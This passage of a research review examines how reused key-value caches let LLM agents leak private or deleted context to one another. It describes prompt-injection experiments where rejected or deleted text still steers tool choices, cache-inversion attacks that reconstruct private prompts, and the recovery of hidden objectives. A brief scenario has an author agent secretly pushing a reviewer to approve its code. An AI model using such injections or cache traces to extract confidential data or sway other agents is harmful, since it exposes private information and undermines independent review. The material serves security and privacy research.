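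The experiment tested seven *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token, on nine versions of the task. The text was a plain statement, a suggestion or a command, and it arrived as a retrieved document, a tool's output or a user's message. The models chose red-canary in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. The plain statement caused 7 of the 25 failures, even though it gave no order.

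The old cache still held the rejected text's own keys and values. The procedure prefills the system prompt, the task and the rejected text, then adds the final instruction, so the new tokens could attend to "red-canary" directly. The study therefore doesn't show that later text keeps traces of deleted text, because the old cache ended with the rejected step. This also made the cache easy to repair. All the failures disappeared when Zhang and Yang cut it off where the rejected step began. The same cut would not work for Alice's message, because the message comes after her private text and would be removed too.

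Three of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Phi-4 and Seed-OSS-36B, never chose red-canary. Their caches also held the rejected text, but these models chose finance-desk even when the text was openly in the prompt, apparently because they prioritized the recipient in the system prompt. The old cache and the open prompt led to the same choice in all 63 cases. This is expected, because continuing from a cached beginning is ordinary prefix caching and performs the same computation.

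The unchanged output of these three models thus reflects how they handle conflicting instructions and doesn't show whether the text was available to them. Each test also recorded only the model's most likely output, so it would have missed a smaller shift toward red-canary. Zhang and Yang don't claim to know why some models resisted. Size alone doesn't explain it, since Seed-OSS-36B resisted every time and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they tested separately, failed every time.

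A warning in the system prompt to ignore anything from rejected steps cut failures from 25 to 14 out of 45 across five of the models, but it made no difference for GLM-4-9B, which failed in all nine of its cases. Nothing in the cache marks the text as rejected, so the model cannot match the warning to that text.

This failure occurs only if a program keeps a session's cache. vLLM's prefix caching avoids it by requiring an exact match, but a developer can encounter it without doing anything unusual. Zhang and Yang reproduced it with the rollback function of LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. LangGraph restored the transcript correctly but doesn't manage the model's cache, and the models again chose red-canary in 25 of 45 cases.

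### Deleting the text's own entries

If a program removes the private text's own keys and values, the information can leak only indirectly, through later tokens. To isolate this route, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, gave models a history of facts followed by updates. In one history, Mike Mignola created the comic-book character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, while Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. A later update changes the creator to Stanton. The researchers then hid the original record of the creator and asked who had employed the creator according to the earlier records.

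They compared three treatments of the text after the hidden record. They left its entries alone, recomputed them with the record hidden, or kept their contents and moved them to close the gap. The table gives the share of 600 such questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Later entries left alone | Later entries recomputed | Later entries moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
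| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

Recomputation kept all the words and positions the same, so the drop of 20 to 41 points must come from what the old entries contained. Moving the entries hardly mattered, which is consistent with the earlier point that rotating keys doesn't remove private context.

The models rarely had to produce the answer from traces alone, however, because it was still somewhere in the visible text in 520 of the 600 cases. Almost all of the loss occurred in those cases. The later entries mainly preserved the link that picked out Dark Horse Comics instead of Pixar. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that later tokens often help a model locate a name without storing the name itself. Such a link could still help Bob in a negotiation if he already suspects that Alice's client will accept one of four prices and only needs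 to choose among them.

Later cache entries can even override text still in the model's context. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Bojie Li (2026) gave models an order's status and a rule, such as canceling the order only if its status is "pending". After prefill, Li changed the status to "shipped" by replacing that field's keys and values but left the later entries unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B still acted as if the order were pending. Li fully corrected the decision by recomputing every entry after the field. Qwen3 and Gemma-2 models behaved in much the same way, though in Mistral-7B replacing the field alone achieved about 14 percent of the full effect.

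A few tokens, typically punctuation and line breaks, accounted for most of this change. When Li copied in the cache entries of the eight most influential later tokens from a run with the opposite decision, this reproduced 74 to 79 percent of the change. Copying the entries of eight random tokens reproduced less than 4 percent.

These entries seem to hold a conclusion rather than a copy of the status. In one test, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Transplanting the later entries carried over the reversed decision. Similarly, the encoding of Alice's message might indicate that she will defect, even if it doesn't preserve the wording of her orders.

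Replacing the field alone was enough only when Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before deciding, because it then consulted the field again. Bob can't check a trace against Alice's private text this way, because he can't see that text. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, his choices still changed even though he wrote a private reflection before each decision.

### Four ways to remove a passage

Li and colleagues, who developed KVEraser, compared practical ways of removing a passage after the model has processed the text that follows it. In one test, they inserted a misleading passage into long documents and asked questions about them. In another, the model had to choose a software tool after reading a file containing an instruction to choose a particular wrong one. They kept only cases that Qwen3-8B got right without the inserted text and wrong with it, so recomputing everything after the passage should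 correct every case.

The table shows how many errors remained with the other methods. The counts in parentheses, calculated from the paper's percentages, are errors in which the model followed the deleted text, either by using the misleading passage or by choosing the attacker's tool.

| Method | Errors in 822 questions | Errors in 100 tool choices |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the passage's entries and shift the rest | 329 (168) | 72 (53) |
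| Tell the model to ignore the passage | 625 (388) | 38 (38) |
| Recompute the first 15% of what follows | 165 (60) | 58 (44) |
| Recompute a 15% stretch near the end | 325 (168) | 45 (36) |
| KVEraser | 94 (46) | 14 (14) |

The tool choices give the clearest evidence of a trace. After deletion, Qwen3-8B could no longer attend to the malicious file, but it still chose the attacker's tool in 53 of 100 cases. It chose another wrong tool from the catalog in only 16, so general confusion can't explain most of the errors.

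Telling the model to ignore the passage leaves all of the cache entries in place, so the model can still attend to the passage directly. This instruction did much worse than deletion on the questions. It did better on the tool choices, but every remaining error there was the one the attacker wanted.

How well partial recomputation works depends on which tokens are recomputed. Tokens immediately after the deleted passage attend only to text unaffected by it, so their new cache entries are unaffected too. Tokens near the end also attend to the text in between, which the model encoded while the passage was still present. On the questions, recomputing tokens near the end was barely better than deletion alone. On the tool choices, recomputing near the end worked better than recomputing right after the passage, possibly because those prompts put the task history last.

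KVEraser uses a trained component to replace the deleted passage's entries with new ones meant to counteract the passage's influence on the rest of the cache. It made the fewest errors of these methods and was 2.9 to 10.7 times faster than full recomputation. But it leaves the entries after the passage unchanged, so they still contain traces of the deleted text.

A simpler test in the same paper produced more extreme scores. The text contained two sentences that gave different numbers for the same key, and Li and colleagues removed the earlier sentence and asked for the number. These are Llama-3.1-8B's scores:

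| Method | 1,000-token text | 32,000-token text |
|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 100% | 100% |
| Delete and shift | 0% | 3% |
| Tell the model to ignore it | 5% | 51% |
| Recompute the first 15% | 22% | 29% |
| Recompute 15% near the end | 26% | 27% |
| KVEraser | 100% | 100% |

Li and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B's errors on this task and found that deletion and partial recomputation often made the model give the correct number along with irrelevant ones. In these cases, editing the cache disrupted the model without making it output the deleted number, so the zero does not mean that the deleted number leaked every time. When the model was instead instructed to ignore the sentence, it increasingly gave both the deleted number and the remaining one as the texts got longer.

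A model can answer correctly while its cache still holds traces of deleted text. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed the entries for selected exchanges from the conversation memory of Gemma 3 models. The models then disclosed fewer of the deleted answers than when told to forget them, but an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) reports a similar result for Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that compresses part of its past into a running memory. The model could stop stating a deleted record, yet an evaluator who knew the possible answers could still detect the record's influence. In all 80 contexts tested, replaying the remaining text from a saved checkpoint produced a memory that matched one that had never stored the record.

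### Reasoning hidden behind a summary

The models in *MEMENTO*, which Microsoft Research trained from Qwen3, Phi-4 and Olmo 3, summarize their reasoning in blocks. After a model summarizes a block, the program deletes the block's cache entries to save memory but keeps the summary's entries, which the model computed while attending to the whole block. Alice likewise computes her message's entries while attending to her private plan, even when Bob can attend to the message but not the plan.

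As mentioned earlier, recomputing the summaries' encodings without the blocks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 15 points. The test used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students. The lower score comes from only eight attempts per problem, but its implied standard error is about 3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

Unfamiliarity could explain part of the effect, because the model had trained with the original encodings and never with recomputed ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the encodings that carried private context were the ones unfamiliar to Bob.

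MEMENTO's training also encouraged the model to store useful information in its summaries. Later tokens couldn't attend to the blocks, so anything they needed from them had to come through the summaries' words or encodings. Ordinary training encourages this less, so the 15-point drop may overstate how much information a message from an ordinarily trained Alice would carry.

The project's passcode test, described earlier, avoids some of these difficulties because the random digits were useless for the task and the model didn't have to act on them. The researchers also tried to read the digits from the next summary, which the model wrote after the block's entries were gone. Guessing would recover 10 percent of the digits. The trained network recovered 26.7 percent with Qwen3-8B, down from 65 percent, and 23.0 percent with Qwen3-32B. As expected, it did no better than chance from the summary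 before the block.

The digits must have passed from one summary's encoding to the next. In Qwen3-8B, the network recovered 10.8 percent of the digits from the fourth layer of the next summary's encoding and 26.5 percent from the last layer, which fits the layer-by-layer account given earlier.

In a four-layer toy model, the signal was still detectable seven blocks later, at 1.3 times the chance rate. The amount of leakage stayed roughly constant as the model's accuracy rose from 77 to 95 percent, and the researchers conclude that the leak comes from the architecture, not from learning. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this test, because the model was already fairly good at its task at 77 percent and the result doesn't show how much a model stores before it has learned anything.

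*AbridgeKV* (2026) replaces the written summary with special pause tokens, whose cache entries the model learns to use as storage. In 372 tests, the researchers planted a value in a block of reasoning, removed the block's entries, and later asked for the value. The model recalled it 73 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent when it kept the full cache. Removing the pause tokens' entries reduced recall to zero. Recall was no worse after eight blocks had been compressed than after one. The model produced the hidden value itself, without a trained decoder. But it had learned to store information this way, so the result shows how much a few entries can hold without establishing how much they normally hold.

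### Short answers that stand for long reasoning

An ordinary model can also benefit from encodings that reflect hidden reasoning. In *Log-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without extra training. Their system solves a task in several rounds, encodes all of the model's responses together, and stores only the entries for the last response. When a new task arrives, it retrieves the three most relevant stored responses, rotates their keys to the right positions and adds them to the cache. This experiment is closer to Alice and Bob than the others are, because the call that reads the entries has a different task from the call that produced them.

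The table gives accuracy on new questions. GPQA and MMLU-Pro mostly test science and mathematics, and the other two sets require the model to combine facts from several documents.

| What the model receives from earlier tasks | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.5% | 41.3% | 27.0% | 51.6% |
| Text of all the reasoning | 17.0% | 39.7% | 27.8% | 56.9% |
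| Text of the last response | 18.5% | 42.0% | 30.7% | 55.0% |
| Last response, encoded alone | 19.3% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 48.3% |
| Last response, encoded with the earlier reasoning in view | 30.4% | 42.3% | 32.2% | 55.2% |
| Only the final answer or follow-up query, encoded with the reasoning in view | 25.9% | 42.0% | 29.3% | 56.2% |

The most useful comparison for leakage is between the two encodings of the last response, which differ in whether the model could attend to the earlier reasoning. Access to that reasoning raised accuracy on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 11.1 points. The 6.9-point gain on 2WikiMultiHop is the most convincing because it comes from about 1,200 questions. The largest gain, on GPQA, comes from only about 135 questions and barely exceeds what chance could produce. Oddly, the system scored lower on GPQA questions whose past solutions were in the store (24.6 percent) than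 on new ones (30.4 percent), so luck probably inflated the score on new questions.

The encoding that reflected the reasoning had a much smaller advantage over the plain text of the last response, beating it by 0.2 to 1.5 points outside GPQA. On 2WikiMultiHop, the full text of the reasoning did better than either. A response encoded alone lacks its earlier context, and much of the benefit of the earlier reasoning may come from making up for that loss.

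Chen and colleagues also tried storing only the entries for the final answer or follow-up query, which can be a few tokens long. This cut storage by a factor of about six and still beat the full text of the reasoning on three of the four sets. They take this as a sign that a few entries can represent a long line of reasoning. However, they didn't test the same few words as text or with an encoding computed without the reasoning, so it isn't clear how much the hidden reasoning contributed.

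## How much private text can be recovered from a cache

The experiments so far detected a surname, a few digits or a choice between two options. Recovering Alice's instructions word for word is a much bigger task, and how hard it is depends on which cache entries the observer holds. An engineer who copies the server's memory gets the entries for every token the model processed, including those in her instructions and plan. Someone who receives only the entries for "My client is asking $9,000" has to infer the instructions from the traces they left in those entries. In nearly all published reconstructions, the observer had the entries for the private tokens themselves.

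### The injectivity theorem

A function is *injective* if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard language models almost surely have this property. Let r(s; θ) be the final state of the last token in prompt s, for a model with parameters θ. Then, with probability one,

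s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The proof makes these assumptions:

- The model reads from left to right, with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per layer.
- Its components are *real-analytic*, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. Softmax and common activation functions such as GELU qualify.
- The initial parameters are random draws from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
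- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The argument takes one pair of prompts at a time and looks at the squared distance between their states:

h(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)|²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of parameters that separates the two prompts, for example by setting an attention head so that the last token attends almost entirely to the first place where the prompts differ. Random initial parameters therefore have zero probability of failing to separate the prompts. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch or bend a region of parameter space but almost never reduces it to zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts,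 so the set of parameters that fail to separate at least one pair also has no volume.

They also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-token state in any model they tested. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart at the final layer, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again with no collisions. These tests cover almost none of the possible prompts. With the vocabulary of Gemma 3 1B, single-token prompts alone form more than 34 billion pairs.

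The theorem concerns the state of the last token. The last token of Alice's message is public, but its state depends on everything before it, so in principle that state alone identifies her entire private context.

The cache, however, holds only keys and values, not the final state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to the last token's state at each layer, except where some pair of prompts produces the same state whatever the parameters are. This happens at the input to the first layer for prompts that end in the same word, because the model looks up those vectors by word alone. The exception shouldn't arise higher up, but both proofs are about states, not keys and values. In most recent models, a layer's keys and values contain fewer numbers than the state they come from, so two different states could still produce the same cache entries.

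The theorem establishes dependence but not recoverability. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise", which is fair for someone who has the states of all the tokens but overstated for someone who has only those of the public message.

### What rounding does to the theorem

The proof treats parameters and states as real numbers with unlimited precision, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats when it extends the result to models' output probabilities. Computers round these numbers, which is enough to make the theorem false for long prompts. A state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a single state can't distinguish all possible texts of more than about 3,900 tokens, while the model accepts up to 128,000 tokens.

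This doesn't force two sensible prompts to collide, since nearly all possible token sequences are gibberish. When von Strauss rounded the states of Llama 3 and Qwen models to 8 bits, he found no collisions in his sample of prompts. At 4 bits he found a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in 4-bit models, but they rounded the models' weights, not the states, so von Strauss's test is closer to what a server does when it compresses its cache. He also found that the prompts that were hardest to tell apart became even harder to tell apart as they got longer, and he notes that the proof doesn't cover common training shortcuts, such as clipping and low-precision updates.

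None of this gives Alice much protection, because an observer can work out which of four prices is in her instructions as long as the four prices have different encodings.

### When the observer has every entry

Nikolaou and colleagues used their theorem to build SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly. It needs the model and the states of every token at one layer, including the private tokens. Once the earlier tokens are known, only one entry in the vocabulary fits the next state, so SIPIT can recover the text one token at a time. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, it checks at most T × |V| candidates. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts they tried, in an average of 28 seconds. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts they tried with 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

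*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studied a method that adjusts a continuous vector by gradient descent and converts it to a token only at the end. It also requires the model and the last-layer state at every position. With GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9 percent of ten-token web texts exactly, and 97.5 percent with a longer search over more candidates. SIPIT recovered all 100 texts in a shared test set exactly and was 27 to 47 times faster.

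Most of the slower method's errors were on very common tokens, such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose vectors lie close to many others. It recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly. This is bad for Alice, because a rival would find the digits much more useful than the common words.

These two studies used states. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, reconstructed text from cached keys and values, in work published at the 2026 NDSS security symposium. Their observer is a cloud provider that can read the whole cache, including the private tokens' entries, and has the model's weights. They tested three approaches on 1,000 real chatbot conversations and scored the similarity in meaning between the original and the reconstruction, where 1 is a perfect match:

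| Approach | What it assumes | Where it works | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion: undo the multiplication that produced the entry | A key or value matrix that the observer can invert | First layer only, mainly in older models | 1.00 on two of five models, at most 0.23 on the rest |
| Collision: find text that produces matching entries | A local copy of the model, or a close relative | Any single layer, in every architecture tested | 0.45 to 0.92 |
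| Collision with calibration | Also, a chance to see the caches that known texts produce | The same | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Injection: have the model itself repeat what the cache holds | The entries from all layers, and a way to run the model on them | Every architecture tested | 0.42 to 0.77 |

(The scores are for observers who had the exact model.)

Inversion fails on most newer models because several attention heads share the same keys and values, so the matrices turn a long vector into a shorter one and have no unique inverse. This doesn't make the first layer safe. Only about 128,000 different vectors can enter that layer, one per vocabulary item, and a matrix without an inverse can still map each of them to a different output. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) tested a simple linear decoder on each token's own cache entry, in models including one with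 a compressed cache. The decoder typically identified 50 to 80 percent of tokens from a single layer, and all of them from the first layer of the compressed cache.

The collision approach also works when the observer has only a related model, but less well. Luo and colleagues used the public Llama-3.1-8B to attack a version that another developer had fine-tuned. With calibration, the attack scored 0.89 at the first layer and 0.76 at the last, but only 0.26 in the middle. When they used the weights of LLaMA-7B on caches from LLaMA-2-7B, every approach failed. Keeping its weights secret therefore gives a company some protection from outsiders, but none from whoever runs its servers.

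Attacks on related systems have had similar results, always with the private tokens' own vectors available. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) reports recovery of 94 to 98 percent of tokens from the activations that a user's device sends to a server. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) reports an attack on a scrambled cache that picked the right private value out of 100 candidates 97.5 percent of the time. Luo and colleagues also propose a scrambling defense, KV-Cloak. The decoders in *LCGuard*, which succeeded in 76 to 90 percent of attacks on unprotected caches, had entries for everything the sender had processed.

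These results apply directly to whole-cache handoff. They also apply to Prompt Choreography if someone gains access to the server, because the entries for Alice's plan are in the same shared cache as everything else.

### When the observer has only the message

Without the private tokens' entries, the observer can no longer recover the text one token at a time. For a 20-token secret, SIPIT checks at most 20 × 128,000 candidates, or about 2.6 million, when every state is available. An observer who has only the public message's entries cannot confirm the first private token without also guessing the other 19, and there are about 10¹⁰² combinations. Knowledge of the language rules out most of them but leaves far too many to try. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

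An observer who knew Alice's whole context except the price could easily find it by encoding her message under each of the four possible prices and seeing which result matched the cache. But that context includes a private plan she wrote before the message, and the message's encoding depends on every word of the plan. An observer who doesn't know the plan can't reproduce her encoding exactly under any price.

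The approaches of Luo and colleagues run into the same difficulty. Inverting the message's first-layer entries returns only the public words. Matching fails at the first public token, because that token's higher-layer entries depend on all the unknown text before it. An attacker can still ask the model about the private text, as the surname test by Ikeda and colleagues showed.

No published study seems to have measured how much private text an observer can recover word for word from only the keys and values of an ordinary message. The closest evidence comes from trained decoders, which don't need an exact match.

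In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) gave their decoder only the state of the last token in a 16-token Wikipedia passage, to measure how much that state holds about the earlier tokens. The decoder recovered roughly half the words, with overlap scores from 0.46 to 0.64 depending on the model. It usually recovered the topic even when it didn't recover the wording. But recovery fell as the passages got longer, and Alice's private context could easily run to hundreds of tokens.

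In *MEMENTO*'s passcode test, a network tried to recover five-digit passcodes from only the summary's keys and values. None of the test passcodes had appeared in its training. It got 65 percent of digits right with Qwen3-8B and 71 percent with Qwen3-32B. If its errors were independent, it would recover the whole passcode in about 12 and 18 percent of cases, respectively, compared with 1 in 100,000 by guessing. Those rates would be alarming if the secret were a price, but the network had trained on thousands of examples with known passcodes, and MEMENTO's own training favors storing information in the summary's keys and values.

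The test closest to Alice's situation is Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, which used an ordinary model, Qwen3.5-9B. They trained an interpreter to read the model's states at one middle layer, for the last 128 tokens of a response, and to list the instructions in the prompt. The interpreter received no states from the prompt itself. For comparison, they recomputed the states of the same response while blocking attention to the prompt, which gives a clean encoding. They also asked GPT-5.5 to infer the instructions from the response's text. The table shows the share of instructions that each recovered:

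| Type of prompt | Conditioned states | Clean states | Text only (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 97.7% | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Rules about role, style or format | 76.1% | 48.1% | 44.4% |
| A hidden objective | 64.6% | 32.8% | 46.1% |
| Instructions injected by an attacker | 68.5% | 41.2% | 53.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 53.8% | 59.0% |

For ordinary requests, the response reveals nearly all of the private text, and the conditioned states add little. They add most when the response doesn't need to mention the instructions. In the third row, the interpreter recovered 84.4 percent of the covert goals and GPT-5.5 recovered 55.6 percent, not counting the harmless cover role around them. When Alice is ordered to defect, her instructions are very similar to a covert goal.

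The gap between the first two columns exaggerates the leak. In the last two types of prompt, GPT-5.5 recovered more from the text than the interpreter did from the clean states, even though those states come from the same text. The interpreter was trained only on conditioned states, so it probably read the clean ones badly. Its advantage over GPT-5.5 is about 18 points for hidden objectives and 15 for injected instructions, and a text reader trained for the task might narrow it further. Gressel and colleagues treat the blocked-attention runs as a robustness test rather than a precise separation of the two sources.

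Alice's cache also differs from the interpreter's input, because it holds keys and values from every layer rather than states from one. The interpreter's score rose steadily as it read more of the response, from 16 tokens up to 128, and "My client is asking $9,000" is shorter than 16 tokens. The scoring also accepted any paraphrase with the same meaning, so an interpreter like this might reveal that Alice has a minimum price but not the amount.

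## What leakage does to privacy and to games, simulations and joint work

The damage from a leak depends on what the agents are supposed to keep from one another, and why. If Bob could tell from Alice's encoding that her client has a minimum price, her client would have reason to worry, even if Bob didn't learn the amount. A similar hint passed between three agents solving a mathematics problem together would probably do no harm.

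### Games, negotiation and role-play

Researchers use games between agents to study how models bargain, lie and decide whom to trust. These games need players who know different things. If Bob reuses Alice's encodings, the transcript may look normal, but the researcher may misread it. Suppose Alice's client would accept as little as $7,000, Bob's would pay up to $9,000, and such pairs usually settle near $8,000. If a trace of her client's flexibility makes Bob hold out until the price reaches $7,400, he will look like a better negotiator than he is. If a leak makes Bob disbelieve a good bluff, Alice will look like a poor liar.

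Comparing two versions of a game doesn't necessarily cancel the error from leakage. An encoding can leak the most when its author bluffs, so the leak would mostly affect games in which Alice bluffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, cache reuse lowered Bob's cooperation most when Alice had secret orders to defect.

Systems like Prompt Choreography can reuse encodings only between agents that run on the same model. In a tournament between models, a model's games against itself might therefore use the cache while its games against rivals use text. A leak in the cached games would then look like a difference in how models treat their own copies.

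Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested how much it matters whether simulated people know one another's secrets. They had GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B act out 90 social scenarios, such as haggling over an antique chair, in three ways. In the realistic version, each agent had only its own character's goals and secrets. In the "mindreader" version, each agent also had the other character's. In the script version, a single model call received both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. GPT-4 then scored how well the characters achieved their goals.

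Overall, mindreaders and scripts scored significantly higher than realistic agents. The mindreaders did about as well as the scripts when two strangers at a party had to find out whether they had a mutual friend. They did significantly worse than the scripts when the characters haggled, so knowing the other side's goal wasn't enough to match the scripts there.

The scripts ended in a sale 94 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the realistic agents. Much of this gap may come from an agreeable style rather than from information, because when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on scripts, its agents reached a deal 93 percent of the time without seeing each other's goals.

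The party scenario is better evidence. On average, the mutual friend's name first appeared 13 percent of the way through the scripts, compared with 39 percent of the way through the realistic agents' conversations. The fine-tuned agents tried to copy this, but in one example the agent started by asking about someone the other guest didn't know. A researcher who suspects a leak could likewise look for a player who gets a hidden fact right sooner than the conversation should allow.

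The mindreaders could read the secrets as plain text, so a leaked trace would usually have a weaker effect than this. The two models are also several generations old.

Cache reuse is easy to overlook in a simulation because it doesn't change the prompts. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that a simulation is well defined only if it specifies who can affect whom and through which channels. They add that developers often leave these details implicit, even though they can dominate the results. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of a well-known 2023 simulation to discover that it wrote its conversations using a single model call with access to every agent's information. They propose that researchers publish a "simulation card" describing such choices. The card should also record whether agents reuse one another's encodings.

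Many simulations already have problems with what their agents know. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), revised in September 2026, reports that 91.1 percent of 576 audited social simulations broke at least one of six rules for valid design. When the researchers repeated five experiments under those rules, the original effects often vanished or reversed. One rule is that agents shouldn't know what an experiment is testing, but six recent models identified the purpose from the instructions in 65.2 percent of cases.

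The audit did not cover caches, but cache reuse could break the same rule. In a typical study of conformity, several agents have private orders to give a wrong answer, and the researcher watches whether another agent goes along. If that agent reuses the others' encodings, it may repeat the wrong answer because the encodings carry traces of the orders, and the researcher would mistake this for social pressure.

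### Confidential data

Suppose a hospital's agent has a patient's full record, including a cancer diagnosis, and writes to a taxi company's agent: "Please collect Ms. Reyes at nine on Tuesday." A text log would contain the message, sender, receiver and time sent. An auditor would conclude that the hospital had disclosed a name and an appointment, both of which the company needs.

That conclusion would be correct if the company's agent had encoded the sentence itself. If it had reused the hospital's encoding, it would also have received vectors that the model computed with the diagnosis in its context, and the log wouldn't show this. The auditor would need a record of how the system passed on the message and what the model could attend to when encoding it. Saving the vectors wouldn't be enough, because a failed attempt to decode them is only weak evidence that they don't reveal the diagnosis.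 Similarly, Brito and Baquero (2026) argue in *When Latent Agents Lie* that a program that reads only the agents' visible messages can't detect tampering in the caches sent with them.

Two organizations are unlikely to share a cache today because the large providers keep each organization's cache separate. Leakage is more likely when one vendor hosts agents for several clients on an open-weight model, or when two departments of the same hospital share a system.

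The main privacy benchmarks for agents test only text. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, describe a scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation to the user after sending the patient's complete medical record to another agent. To measure how common this is, they wrote 1,000 scenarios in health care, finance, law and business. The typical scenario has 29 private fields, of which the task requires only three. They count a leak when any other field appears in the text, even in paraphrase. The table gives the share of runs with a leak when two agents worked together:

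| Model | Leak in the final answer | Leak in messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

In 41.7 percent of all runs, the agents leaked something internally but the final answer was clean. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of violations that an audit of final answers would miss. That understates their result, because the figure is a share of all runs, including those without a leak. Among runs with a leak, the share is about 61 percent.

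These models are old, and the rates depend heavily on the tasks. In a smaller test of four agent frameworks, messages leaked in only 28 to 35 percent of runs.

*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) uses a harder setting, closer to the car sale. Three to seven agents negotiate, and their private information bears directly on the outcome, so they can't just ignore it. After each of the 200 negotiations, GPT-5 reads the transcript and judges whether a reader could infer each private fact. Even with explicit instructions about what to keep private, agents running on GPT-5 leaked 25.0 percent of the facts and those on Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7 percent. Most of these leaks were partial. GPT-5 agents fully revealed only 5 percent of the facts, but a hint can do harm in a negotiation.

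In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested a single agent that writes to a person on a user's behalf. In one of their 493 cases, an agent must write to John's manager after seeing a lunch with a recruiter in John's calendar. GPT-4 did well when asked whether sharing such information was acceptable, but it leaked the information in about 26 percent of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

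All three benchmarks measure only what the text reveals, so an agent could get a perfect score on each and still leak information through its encodings. One of AgentLeak's seven channels is "shared memory", but this means stored text, not a shared key-value cache. *LCGuard* adapts the three benchmarks to cache sharing, but its agents send no text, so the results don't show what an encoding reveals beyond a written message.

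In most current systems, leakage through the text agents write is probably a bigger problem than leakage through cached encodings. Leakage through the encodings will matter more as agents reveal less in their text or as developers filter it.

El Yagoubi and colleagues built a filter that masks private fields in internal messages and memory. It cut internal leakage from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, while task success fell from 78.6 to 73.9 percent. Cache reuse could undo this protection. If the filter edits a message after the sender has written it, but the receiver gets the original cache, that cache still contains entries for the masked words. To prevent this, the system would have to encode the edited text again.

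European data protection law and the US health privacy law HIPAA both call for organizations to limit the data they share, but it is unclear how these rules apply to messages between agents, even in plain text. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between sharing more data than a task requires, increasing the risk that data will escape, and an unauthorized party actually receiving it. Giving the taxi company's agent the hospital's encoding increases the risk, but it is harder to say whether the company has "received" a diagnosis that nobody has decoded.

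### Independent judgment

Many workflows use several agents because a second opinion can catch a mistake. Suppose three voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right 78 percent of the time, and when all three agree, they are right 93 percent of the time. If a shared influence makes them always give the same answer, their unanimous vote is right only 70 percent of the time, the same as a single vote.

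Debaters and reviewers are supposed to influence one another, but when they exchange only text, they do so through arguments that a person can read. With cache reuse, a reviewing agent might approve a program partly because the author agent's cached encoding of it carries a trace of a private instruction to get the program accepted. This influence wouldn't appear in the reviewer's written reasons. Leakage could also be useful, since a trace of the author's private doubts might make the reviewer more careful.

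This danger is inferred from how encodings work. Bai and Eisner ran voting and debate workflows with cached encodings and measured accuracy, but they did not test whether the agents' errors became more alike.

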